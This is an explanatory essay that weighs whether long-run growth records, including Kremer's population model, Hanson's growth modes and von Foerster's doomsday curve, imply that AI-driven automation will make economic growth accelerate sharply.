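# Does the long-run growth trend imply that machines will come to drive the economy? The arguments for and against

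## The question and the growth theory behind it

Economic growth is the rise in an economy's output, the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year, corrected for inflation. For most of history, growth was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. World output now doubles in about twenty years. Some economists see this acceleration as a sign that growth will speed up again, to a much faster rate, once machines can do the work that people do. Others point out that the richest countries have grown at nearly the same pace for well over a century, through successive waves of new machinery. They expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change that pace slowly or not at all.

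### Two records of growth

The long record covers the whole world and goes back to the start of farming. According to Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, world output growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. So the first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred. The early figures are rough guesses, but the change is so large that errors in them could hardly erase it.

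The short record covers income per person in frontier economies, the richest countries, which grow by developing new technology rather than copying others. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) put American income per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a growth rate of roughly 2 percent a year. Even the Great Depression barely affected the trend. Income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years but was passing its old peak by 1939.

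The records conflict partly because they measure different things. Total output is population times income per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Jones gives both rates for Western Europe and the United States combined, and the last column here shows their sum.

| Period | Income per person, % a year | Population, % a year | Total output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
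| 1–1000 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 2.25 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 2.70 |

Growth in income per person sped up in every period, so population growth alone doesn't explain the acceleration. But population growth slowed after 1900, and within the twentieth century the acceleration nearly disappears. American income per person grew 2.06 percent a year from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007. Growth therefore appears to accelerate in data starting in 1500 but looks nearly constant in data starting in 1900. Davidson would rely on the modern record for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and give the long record more weight for forecasts further ahead. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain what would make growth switch from one pattern to the other.

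### The inference

The argument from the long record to an economy run by machines has four steps:

1. Growth has sped up over the long run.
2. Better technology caused the speed-up.
3. Machines will become able to take over the human part of making goods and of finding new ideas.
4. Therefore growth will break upward, and machines will drive it.

Historical data can test whether growth sped up and whether it did so smoothly. The economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate, with a jump in the rate between one mode and the next. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, grants that a history of separate modes would somewhat weaken the case that machines will come to drive the economy, but says it would still leave open why there should be no further jump.

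Whether technology was the cause is harder to settle. The evidence includes Michael Kremer's population data. The step about machines is a forecast about engineering, and its end point is full automation, when machines can do every production task that people now do.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that human work is what limits growth today, which the first three steps do not establish. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) states this premise explicitly, arguing that growth will probably accelerate once scarce human thinking is no longer essential to production, and that physical capital then becomes the next bottleneck. Most of the disagreement among economists is about this premise.

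To "break upward" here means to reach explosive growth, with output growing at about ten times today's frontier rate. Davidson's threshold is world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, at which it would double in under three years, compared with thirty-five years at 2 percent.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy that grows exponentially grows at a constant rate. At 2 percent a year, it doubles every thirty-five years. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

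*1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a population that starts at 100 million in the year 1, takes 1,000 years to double, and then doubles again and again, each time in half as long as the time before. It reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million around 1500, 800 million around 1750 and 1.6 billion around 1875. The sum of the doubling times, 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on, gets ever closer to 2,000 years but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years and the population is infinite at the end of them.

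One equation covers both kinds of growth. Write y for the size of the economy or population, and let

growth rate = s × y^B

where s and B are fixed numbers. If B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and the time left until infinity is 1 divided by (B × the current growth rate). In the example B is 1 and the growth rate at the start is 0.05 percent a year, which gives the 2,000 years. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. With that value each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

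Nothing real becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to end somewhere. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and, partly as a joke, gave Friday, November 13, 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The curve had fitted two millennia of data but failed within about a decade of its publication, because people had begun to have fewer children than their incomes could support. Anyone who extends the output curve today faces the same difficulty, because a good fit to past data doesn't show when the mechanism behind it will change.

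### What makes output grow

Economists describe that mechanism with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common simple version is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Take 1,000 machines, 1,000 workers and A equal to 1. Output is 1,000 units.

If the factory adds machines but no workers, a second thousand machines lifts output to 1,260, a gain of 260, and a third thousand lifts it to 1,442, a gain of only 182. Each further machine adds less because the workers are already busy with the ones they have, a pattern called diminishing returns. Saving and investing alone therefore cannot keep an economy growing. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output to 2,000, since one could build a second copy of the factory.

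The A in the formula is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. If the same 1,000 machines and 1,000 workers make 1,020 units next year, productivity has risen by 2 percent. Economists can't observe it directly, so they work out how much growth the inputs account for and call the rest productivity growth. Suppose output grows 3 percent while capital grows 3 percent and labour 1.5 percent. Capital accounts for a third of 3, or 1 point, and labour for two-thirds of 1.5, also 1 point. The remaining point is productivity growth.

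This remainder is large. Jones found that output per hour in American private business grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and that total factor productivity supplied 2.0 points, or 80 percent, of that growth. (Jones's method credits productivity with the extra machines that firms bought because productivity had risen.) Total factor productivity is the usual measure of technology, but it also includes other things. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men; by 2008 the figure was 62 percent. Jones and three co-authors estimated that such improvements in the use of talent explain 15 to 20 percent of the growth in output per worker over those years. These improvements didn't require any inventions, so it is somewhat too strong to say that technology caused the growth, even for the period with the best data.

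Ideas still have a special place in the theory because they are nonrival, meaning everyone can use an idea at once without using it up. Jones (2025) compared ideas with computers in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed. A firm needs a million computers to make a million workers more productive with computers, but one new idea can make all of them more productive.

In the factory example, the second factory can use the same designs as the first, so doubling machines and workers is enough to double output. Doubling the level of technology as well raises output to 4,000. Doubling all three therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns.

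Increasing returns make growth accelerate if all the inputs grow when output grows. According to Davidson, they did before about 1880. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards.

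Economists still argue over why the growth rate then held steady. One leading explanation is semi-endogenous growth, the theory that steady technological progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. If that is right, machines that can do research matter a great deal, because they would let an economy turn output into researchers again, without waiting for more people to be born. As Slate Star Codex put it, "AI potentially offers a way to convert money into researchers."

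### Who earns the income, and what can replace what

National income goes partly to the owners of capital (the capital share) and partly to workers (the labour share). By Jones's figures, the capital share of income in American private business was about 34% between 1948 and 2000, and the labour share about 66%. The capital share had risen to nearly 39% by 2012. The capital share bears on the question because the economist William Nordhaus proposed an increase in it as one of the signs to watch for.

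How spending divides between machines and workers as machines improve depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or good replaces another. Suppose machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using half a percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is one half, and spending on machines falls relative to wages. If they use 2 percent more, the elasticity is two, and spending on machines rises relative to wages. The input that improves faster comes to dominate spending when the elasticity is above one, but the scarce input does when it is below one, however much the other improves.

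Computers look like a case of the second kind. They are everywhere now, but Jones told the San Francisco audience that the share of American output spent on them had fallen from about 3 percent to 2 percent over twenty-five years, because prices fell faster than use grew.

The effect on growth is larger. Suppose making a product involves two tasks, one done by machines and one by people, each at a level of 10. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, a standard formula gives an output of 1 / (1/10 + 1/10), which is 5. If the machines become ten times better, output rises to 9.1. As they improve without limit, it approaches 10. If the tasks are instead perfect substitutes, output is their sum, so the tenfold improvement raises it from 20 to 110, and it has no ceiling.

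In the low case, the human task is a weak link, meaning that it is hard to automate and the rest of production cannot do without it. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as showing that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today is no higher than one. They find that if AI makes machines a close enough substitute for labour, almost any standard model yields much faster growth and a labour share that falls towards zero.

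### Three claims that people run together

These terms let us separate three claims that are often treated as one: that technology explains past growth, that machines do a growing share of the work, and that growth will accelerate.

The evidence for the first is good, with the reservation about talent above. Jones and Tonetti (2026) have now tried to measure the second. Their preliminary paper on the American economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimates what would have happened if the set of tasks done by machines had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines and workers went on improving at their actual rates. In private business, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. They explain that machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at the same kind of task, so the economy gains by moving work from people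 to machines. The exact figure deserves some caution because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they themselves call "heroic". Still, if they are even roughly right, machines have been driving American growth for seventy years.

Growth stayed near 2 percent through those seventy years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes at length a 2026 essay in which Jones lists electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Several of them also automated parts of research. The economy may have needed all of them just to maintain that rate. Either way, the third claim does not follow from the second.

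The same history does not refute it, though. In every decade of that record, people still did many tasks that production could not do without, and with an elasticity below one, that is enough to limit output. Full automation would remove that limit, and no past decade resembles it. Jones, who has spent his career studying the 2 percent growth trend, accepts this. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he calls faster growth from automating intelligence "distinctly possible", but says the large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

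## The case that more people make growth faster

If growth has sped up for thousands of years, the cause has probably been increasing for thousands of years too. Population is an obvious candidate, since more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer built a short model of this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and tested it on population estimates going back a million years.

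Kremer's model drew on older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until it presses against the food supply. Ester Boserup reversed the argument in 1965, saying that when people become too numerous for their old methods, they adopt new ones out of necessity. Ronald Lee combined the two views in 1988 and derived accelerating population growth. Kremer built on Lee's work but dropped necessity as the motive. He reasoned that if need drove invention, people should have tried less hard to invent as they grew richer, yet incomes and the pace of invention rose together. He preferred the simpler view of Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

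### Kremer's model

Output (Y) depends on technology (A), people (P) and land (T):

Y = A × P^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

The amount of land never changes, so T can equal 1 and drop out. Income per person is then A / P^(1/3). With eight times as many people and the same technology, each person has half as much, because they all work the same fields. (Kremer leaves the exponents open. One-third is what he calls a generous estimate of land's share.)

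Next comes Malthus. At some level of income, births just replace deaths. Above it the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. Kremer at first assumes that this happens at once, so income always sits at the replacement level, m, and population is whatever the technology can support:

P = (A / m)^3

If technology doubles, population rises eightfold and everyone is as poor as before. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises population by about 3 percent.

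The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use the result. So technology grows in proportion to the number of people, where g stands for how inventive each person is:

growth rate of A = g × P

Population grows three times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = 3 × g × P

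A population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If 100 million people increase by 0.05 percent a year, a billion will increase by 0.5 percent. This is hyperbolic growth with the exponent B equal to 1.

In the model, growth depends on the number of people who can eventually learn from one another, which for most of history means the whole Old World. The model therefore doesn't imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. In Kremer's example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire, but Belgians can use inventions from everywhere.

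India and China seem to count against the argument, since for a long time they had many people, low incomes and few new inventions. Kremer accepts that poor people may have less chance to invent. A baby boom that made everyone poorer could therefore slow technology down, but with these exponents only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In the long run, though, population grows because technology has improved, so there is no fall in income to hold invention back.

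### A million years of population growth

Kremer put together population estimates from one million B.C. to 1990, mostly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He divided the record into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the coefficient on population should be zero. The table gives his estimates, with population in billions and growth in percent a year.

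| Periods used | Number | Coefficient (standard error) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | 0.92 |
| All, weighted by length | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.62 |
| After 200 B.C., counted equally | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | 0.91 |
| After 200 B.C., weighted by length | 27 | 0.548 (0.038) | 0.79 |
| After 200 B.C., evenly spaced | 11 | 1.11 (0.155) | 0.85 |

Growth was about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people. The estimate in the last row is twice as high because the periods are about 200 years long and growth speeds up within them, so the average for a period is well above the rate at its start.

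An R-squared of 0.92 means that population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of that variation comes from the last two centuries. Growth was close to zero in nearly every early period. Weighting the periods by length, which Kremer thinks is the better method, lowers the R-squared to 0.62.

The trend remains even without the modern data. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 B.C., by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. But the rise was uneven. Growth reached 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 B.C., while population stayed at around 190 million between the years 200 and 400. Kremer blames the later setbacks on disasters such as the Mongol conquests, during which China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million. Roodman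 and Ben Garfinkel have since examined more closely whether such series show steady acceleration at all.

Kremer answers worries about the quality of the data rather well. If the atlas puts the population too low in some year, growth from that year to the next estimate will look too fast. This pairs a low population with fast growth, the opposite of the pattern he found, so random errors make the model look worse than it is. The data could wrongly favor the model if the compilers had an accelerating curve in mind when they filled the gaps. As far as Kremer could tell, though, McEvedy and Jones pictured population as jumping after a great invention and then levelling off. Three other sets of estimates gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. The archaeological guesswork mostly concerns the period before 200 B.C., which he could leave out without changing the result.

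The larger problem is that population and its growth rate both rise faster and faster, and many other things might too. Kremer concedes that certain exponential functions of the calendar year fit the record well enough to make population redundant. He argues against one important alternative, in which existing knowledge generates new knowledge and the number of people makes no difference. To reproduce the population record that way, technology's growth rate would have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it didn't. Other possible causes remain, and one world history isn't enough to separate them.

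### Five regions that lost contact

For a second test Kremer needed several histories instead of one, and he found them at the end of the ice age. Around 10,000 B.C. the seas rose over the land bridges, and people in five parts of the world nearly lost contact with one another. If each region started with similar technology and about as many people per square kilometre, the larger regions had more people. In the model they should have pulled ahead. This is how they stood around 1500, when European ships brought some of them back into contact:

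| Region | Land, million km² | People | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas were behind the Old World but had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or way of making fire, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five, with Flinders Island included, one time in 120.

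Those odds only count against luck, and a more important alternative is that larger regions also tend to have more kinds of wild plants and animals that people can domesticate. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, follow the geographer Jared Diamond in using this difference to explain why people in some places began farming earlier than in others. The Old World may have got ahead because it had better species, and five cases are too few to tell whether that or a larger number of inventors was the reason. The Tasmanian case is harder to explain by species, since people don't need domesticated animals to keep making bone needles. It suggests that a very small population has trouble even keeping what it knows.

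Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. When he sets it to match the Old World in 1500, it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the actual figure. The match also requires people to be about six times as inventive as his million-year estimates imply. He can raise the American figure to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, but he acknowledges that the simple model may be at fault. The five regions seem to support the direction of the effect but not its strength.

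### Did better technology mean more people or richer people?

Kremer assumes the Malthusian half of the loop. Ashraf and Galor tested it by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better land or technology should have had more people per square kilometre, but not richer people.

Since nobody measured technology at the time, they mainly used the number of years since people in each country had taken up farming as a stand-in. An earlier start meant better tools, writing and transport later on. In 1500, across the 31 countries with income estimates, a 1 percent longer history of farming went with a population density 1.34 percent higher and an income per person only 0.16 percent higher. Land that was 1 percent more productive went with a density 0.58 percent higher and an income per person 0.04 percent higher. Neither effect on income was statistically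 distinguishable from zero.

To test whether early farming caused higher population density, they predicted when farming began in each region from the wild species that happened to live there. In a sample of 96 countries, the estimated effect on density in 1500 was larger than their earlier estimate.

The evidence on income is weak, because the estimates cover about thirty countries in each year and are partly conjecture. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't show there was none. Allowing for the margin of error, the effect on income in 1500 could have been as high as 0.4 percent, but that is still about a third of the effect on density. Before 1500, better technology does seem to have led mainly to larger populations rather than higher incomes, as Kremer's argument requires.

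### Institutions as a rival explanation

Many economic historians attribute faster growth to institutions. They argue that people invent more when they can expect to profit, and that growth sped up because patents, secure property and courts that enforced contracts arrived. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) combines both explanations in one model. The model includes Kremer's loop, parents who choose how many children to have, and the share of output that pays for inventive work, which represents property rights in a broad sense.

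In the simulation, people in the twentieth century produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as people did in 25,000 B.C. Jones splits the increase into three factors that multiply together:

- 108 from the larger population;
- 4 from older ideas that make new ones easier to find;
- 245 from the larger share of output paid to inventors.

On these numbers, institutions mattered more than population. Jones then reruns the simulation with the share held at its nineteenth-century level. The feedback loop between people and ideas still produces an industrial revolution, but more than 300 years later. He concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, though the one that occurred was not.

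However, Jones inferred the 245 from his model, because he had no record of what inventors earned over 27,000 years. He assumed a share of 5 percent for the twentieth century, and for each earlier period he solved for the share that would make the simulated population match the real one. Anything that sped up population growth and wasn't already in the model therefore counts as property rights, whether it was really science, schooling or sanitation. The share comes out at 0.46 percent for the fourth millennium B.C. and 0.40 percent for the nineteenth century A.D., which is less than half the eighteenth-century figure. It is hard to believe that inventors received a smaller share in the nineteenth century than when the first cities were being built. The model also puts the peak of population growth in 2025, about sixty years late.

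Population and institutions are compatible explanations. Their effects multiply, so good institutions raise growth more where there are more people to respond to them. Jones himself points out that better property rights yield few extra ideas in a small population. He finds that population and institutions were about equally important before 1900.

The division still matters for what comes next. Population is part of a loop, in which its growth causes more growth. In Jones's model the inventors' share isn't part of that loop, and it can't rise forever, since from 5 percent it could increase at most twentyfold. The more of the modern speed-up that came from institutions, the less we can learn from the long record about how strong the loop is.

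### Doomsday, and how the world avoided it

Followed to its end, Kremer's simple model gives an infinite population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had reached their date of November 13, 2026 by the same kind of curve, without any economics. They reasoned that animals compete with one another as they multiply, but that people can communicate, and so can join forces against nature and do better the more of them there are. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula:

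population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Von Foerster's formula missed the population estimates by about 7 percent on average. For the middle of the twentieth century, it implies growth of about half a percentage point per billion people, almost exactly Kremer's coefficient. The predicted doomsday date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the forecast named that day because it was von Foerster's birthday.

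Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, world population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. There were about 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations data cited by DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. But the population was growing by only a little under 1 percent a year, whereas Kremer's coefficient implies 4.3 percent.

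The failure was hard to see for a long time because population had run ahead of the curve. For 1980 the formula gives 4.0 billion people, but the actual population was 4.45 billion. Population growth had peaked in the late 1960s and was already slowing by then, but the curve took another decade or so to catch up. A historian whom Gibbs interviewed dates the failure to about 1993. Anyone who checks a growth forecast by looking at levels can be similarly late to notice a slowdown.

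Luis Rocha, who discussed the "doomsday" paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never believed in the date. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate a system whose members can change their behaviour, and to prompt people to act on population growth. Von Foerster's paper does end by calling for a way to hold families to just above two children. Nobody had to impose this on most of the world, because people chose smaller families themselves.

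Kremer's fuller model explains why they would. He drops the assumption that population adjusts at once and lets its growth depend on income, rising while people are poor and falling once they are well off. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up and income stays near the replacement level. But a larger population improves technology faster, so population has to grow faster still to hold income down, and it will only do so if people are slightly better off. Income therefore creeps upward. There is also a limit to how fast people multiply. If the limit is about 2 percent a year, then at half a percentage point per billion people, population can no longer keep up once there are just under 4 billion. The world had 3.7 billion in 1970. (This is an illustration and not an independent check, since both numbers come from the same record.)

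Past that point, income rises quickly and families get smaller. According to other economists' work that Kremer cites, families have fewer children because parents' time, especially women's, becomes more valuable and education matters more. In the whole change, which demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, so population growth speeds up. Then birth rates fall by more than death rates did, and population growth slows.

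So the acceleration ended the feedback loop that had driven it. Technology kept improving because there were still billions of people to improve it, but these improvements no longer led to ever more inventors.

Jones's research equation implies that slower population growth should eventually slow technological progress, but national statistics show little sign of harm yet. In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Straus describes 2026 research by Scott and three other economists that finds lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. This counts against the expectation that a country with few births will soon fall behind. It does little to weaken Kremer's argument, which is about the world as a whole and allows a small country to rely on ideas from abroad.

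### Machines in the place of people

More output no longer leads to more people, but the rest of the loop remains. Machines that did the work of workers and researchers would restore the missing link, which is the point of Slate Star Codex's remark about converting money into researchers. P in Kremer's equations would then count both people and machines, and it would rise with output again. The new link could even be stronger than the old one, because a factory can add machines faster than a family can add children, so the limit of about 2 percent a year would no longer apply.

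The argument extends to machines only if a machine counts as a full member of the population, P, and no essential task still depends on people, whose number isn't growing much. Kremer's evidence can't test this, because his data cover only humans.

Someone also has to keep buying the machines. In the Malthusian world, extra food led to extra people without anyone having to plan or invest. A company will build another thousand machine researchers only if it expects them to be profitable, and its owners may at some point prefer to spend the money on themselves. Parents made a similar choice in the twentieth century when they had fewer children, and that was enough to stop a two-thousand-year-old trend.

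Machines need energy, materials and sites. If the supply of any of these is fixed, it will limit machines as land limits human workers, and each new machine will add less than the one before. Growth could still accelerate, as it did over the million years Kremer studied, when land was fixed but better technology made up for it. Jones's general condition for acceleration is that the gain from sharing ideas must outweigh the loss from crowding more workers onto the same land.

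Accelerating growth also requires that new ideas not become too hard to find. Kremer tried a version of his model in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so the percentage gain shrinks as technology improves. Growth still accelerated, with the growth rate rising roughly as the two-thirds power of population. But that result assumes that 1 percent better technology brings 3 percent more people. How many more machines it would bring depends on what they cost to build and run, which population records don't show.

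## Hanson's case that growth comes in stages and a faster one may follow

In Kremer's loop, growth speeds up a little each generation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reads roughly the same records as a series of growth modes with rare jumps between them. If Hanson is right, anyone living between two jumps would see steady growth, so a century of it is only weak evidence against another jump.

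In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted this pattern to two million years of world output. He rewrote the paper several times in 2000, changing both the data and the forecast.

### Two million years of output

Hanson started from a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. For early periods, DeLong inferred income from population growth, since a very poor population that grows faster is probably eating a little better. Coefficient Giving credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over so long a span. But the early output figures are mostly derived from population figures. These come largely from the atlas that Kremer used, and What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the atlas's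 method as educated guesswork.

Hanson's result depends partly on an adjustment in the data. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To account for this, he multiplied output per person since then by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his own words. This adds an average of about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over two centuries, which helps explain why Hanson has the world economy doubling every 15 years rather than the usual 20 or so.

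Hanson's other choice was which data to use for the hunting era. In spring 2000 he replaced DeLong's oldest figures, which came from a single forty-year-old source, with two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people in two million B.C. and half a million around 750,000 B.C. With the atlas's figure for 10,000 B.C., he had three data points for nearly two million years.

### Three modes

Hanson's first model adds up several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. Suppose an old sector of size 1,000 grows 0.1 percent a year and a new one of size 1 grows 5 percent. After 70 years the total is growing by only a quarter of a percent a year, but after 200 years it is growing by 4.7 percent, because the new sector has become nearly the whole economy.

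Hanson needed four terms to match the record this way, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The average error was 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which became infinite in 2004. But a closer fit is to be expected, because four terms have eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a hyperbola. Hanson also had trouble interpreting the 58-year term, which seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

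He therefore tried a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If the power a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher power makes the change from one mode to the next sharper, and a power close to zero makes it very slow. Three modes now fitted slightly better than four had before, with the same number of parameters. The table gives Hanson's estimates from May 2000, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage for comparison.

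| Mode | Doubling time | Came to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings within the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | 150-fold | 8.9 (output × 480) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 250-fold | 7.6 (output × 190) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | over 9.2 (output × 590) |

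The change to farming was sharp, with a power of 2.4. Hanson attributes this to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, so that one way of life replaced the other. For industry the power was only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms often adopted industrial technology, so the two grew together. With these values, farming's weight in the overall growth rate took about 2,400 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths, which is under three of farming's doubling times. The same change for industry takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy of industry's doubling times.

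The dates for industry look odd, and the programmer Hal Finney questioned them in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Finney 2000), a message to a mailing list where Hanson had announced a draft. Finney asked whether agriculture was really still bigger than industry, and how the economy could double every 6.3 years when nobody had seen it do so. Hanson (2000) replied that the world was in the middle of the transition, where growth is only half of what it will be at the end. On agriculture, Hanson concedes in the May revision that much of today's non-farm economy has to count as part of the "old" mode.

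If that reply is right and the transition is half finished, growth should still be rising, from about 5 percent a year in 2000 to about 5.7 percent in 2026. But an economy that doubles in twenty years grows by 3.5 percent a year, and DeLong's allowance for new goods would close only part of the gap.

Hanson tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. Output rose 37-fold on his series. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold rise, but the CES version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold because it put the industrial transition around 2060. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. He concluded that the method is better at estimating how fast a mode grows than when it arrives.

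Hanson suggests that science grew at the new rate before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If he is right, the next mode might already exist as some small, very fast-growing activity. He points to computer hardware, which was doubling every year or two.

### When the next mode might come

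Hanson forecasts the next jump by assuming it will resemble the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

The predicted date is much less precise. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains, the next mode would arrive in 2072. Counting the doublings slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The simple sum of exponentials gives dates from 1963 to 2162, with a doubling time between under three weeks and four years.

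Hanson forecast much faster growth in later versions of his paper than in the first. In the first version of *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In another paper, he gave that version's median forecast as a doubling time of one to two years, starting around 2025. That date has passed without such a change, although a median forecast leaves a 50% chance that it comes later. By March 2000 he had shortened the doubling time to weeks. He kept it at weeks in the April and May revisions and shortened it to days in a later version.

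But Hanson's wording became more careful. In May he wrote that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century; in the later text, which Cold Takes quotes, he wrote "could see". The final abstract of that later version begins its forecast with "This weakly suggests that within the next century a new mode might appear". He was blunter in an earlier draft, where he called the data "questionable" and the model "vastly oversimplified".

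Hanson described what such a jump would look like in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) forwarded to another mailing list. If the change were as gradual as the one to industry, and growth were 6 percent in 2040, the increase in 2041 would be no bigger than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth would then be 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. Anyone waiting for the statistics to confirm the change would have perhaps two years to prepare.

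### Machines that help workers and then replace them

None of this explains what could make an economy grow so fast. Hanson himself had recently argued, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), that any single technology was unlikely to bring about very high growth quickly, because production needs land, energy, skilled people, distribution and legal approval, and a technology that improves one of these is soon limited by the others. He guessed from trends in saving that the world might reach such growth around 2150.

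Human labour is the most likely exception, since nearly everything requires it. In the 2004 essay, Hanson put its share of world income at 70 percent. Cheap workers would save most of what people spend, while cheap energy or land would save only a small part.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* works out the consequences of machine intelligence in a standard growth model, changed only so that labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to do the same jobs. Ordinary computers are a separate input that makes labour more valuable.

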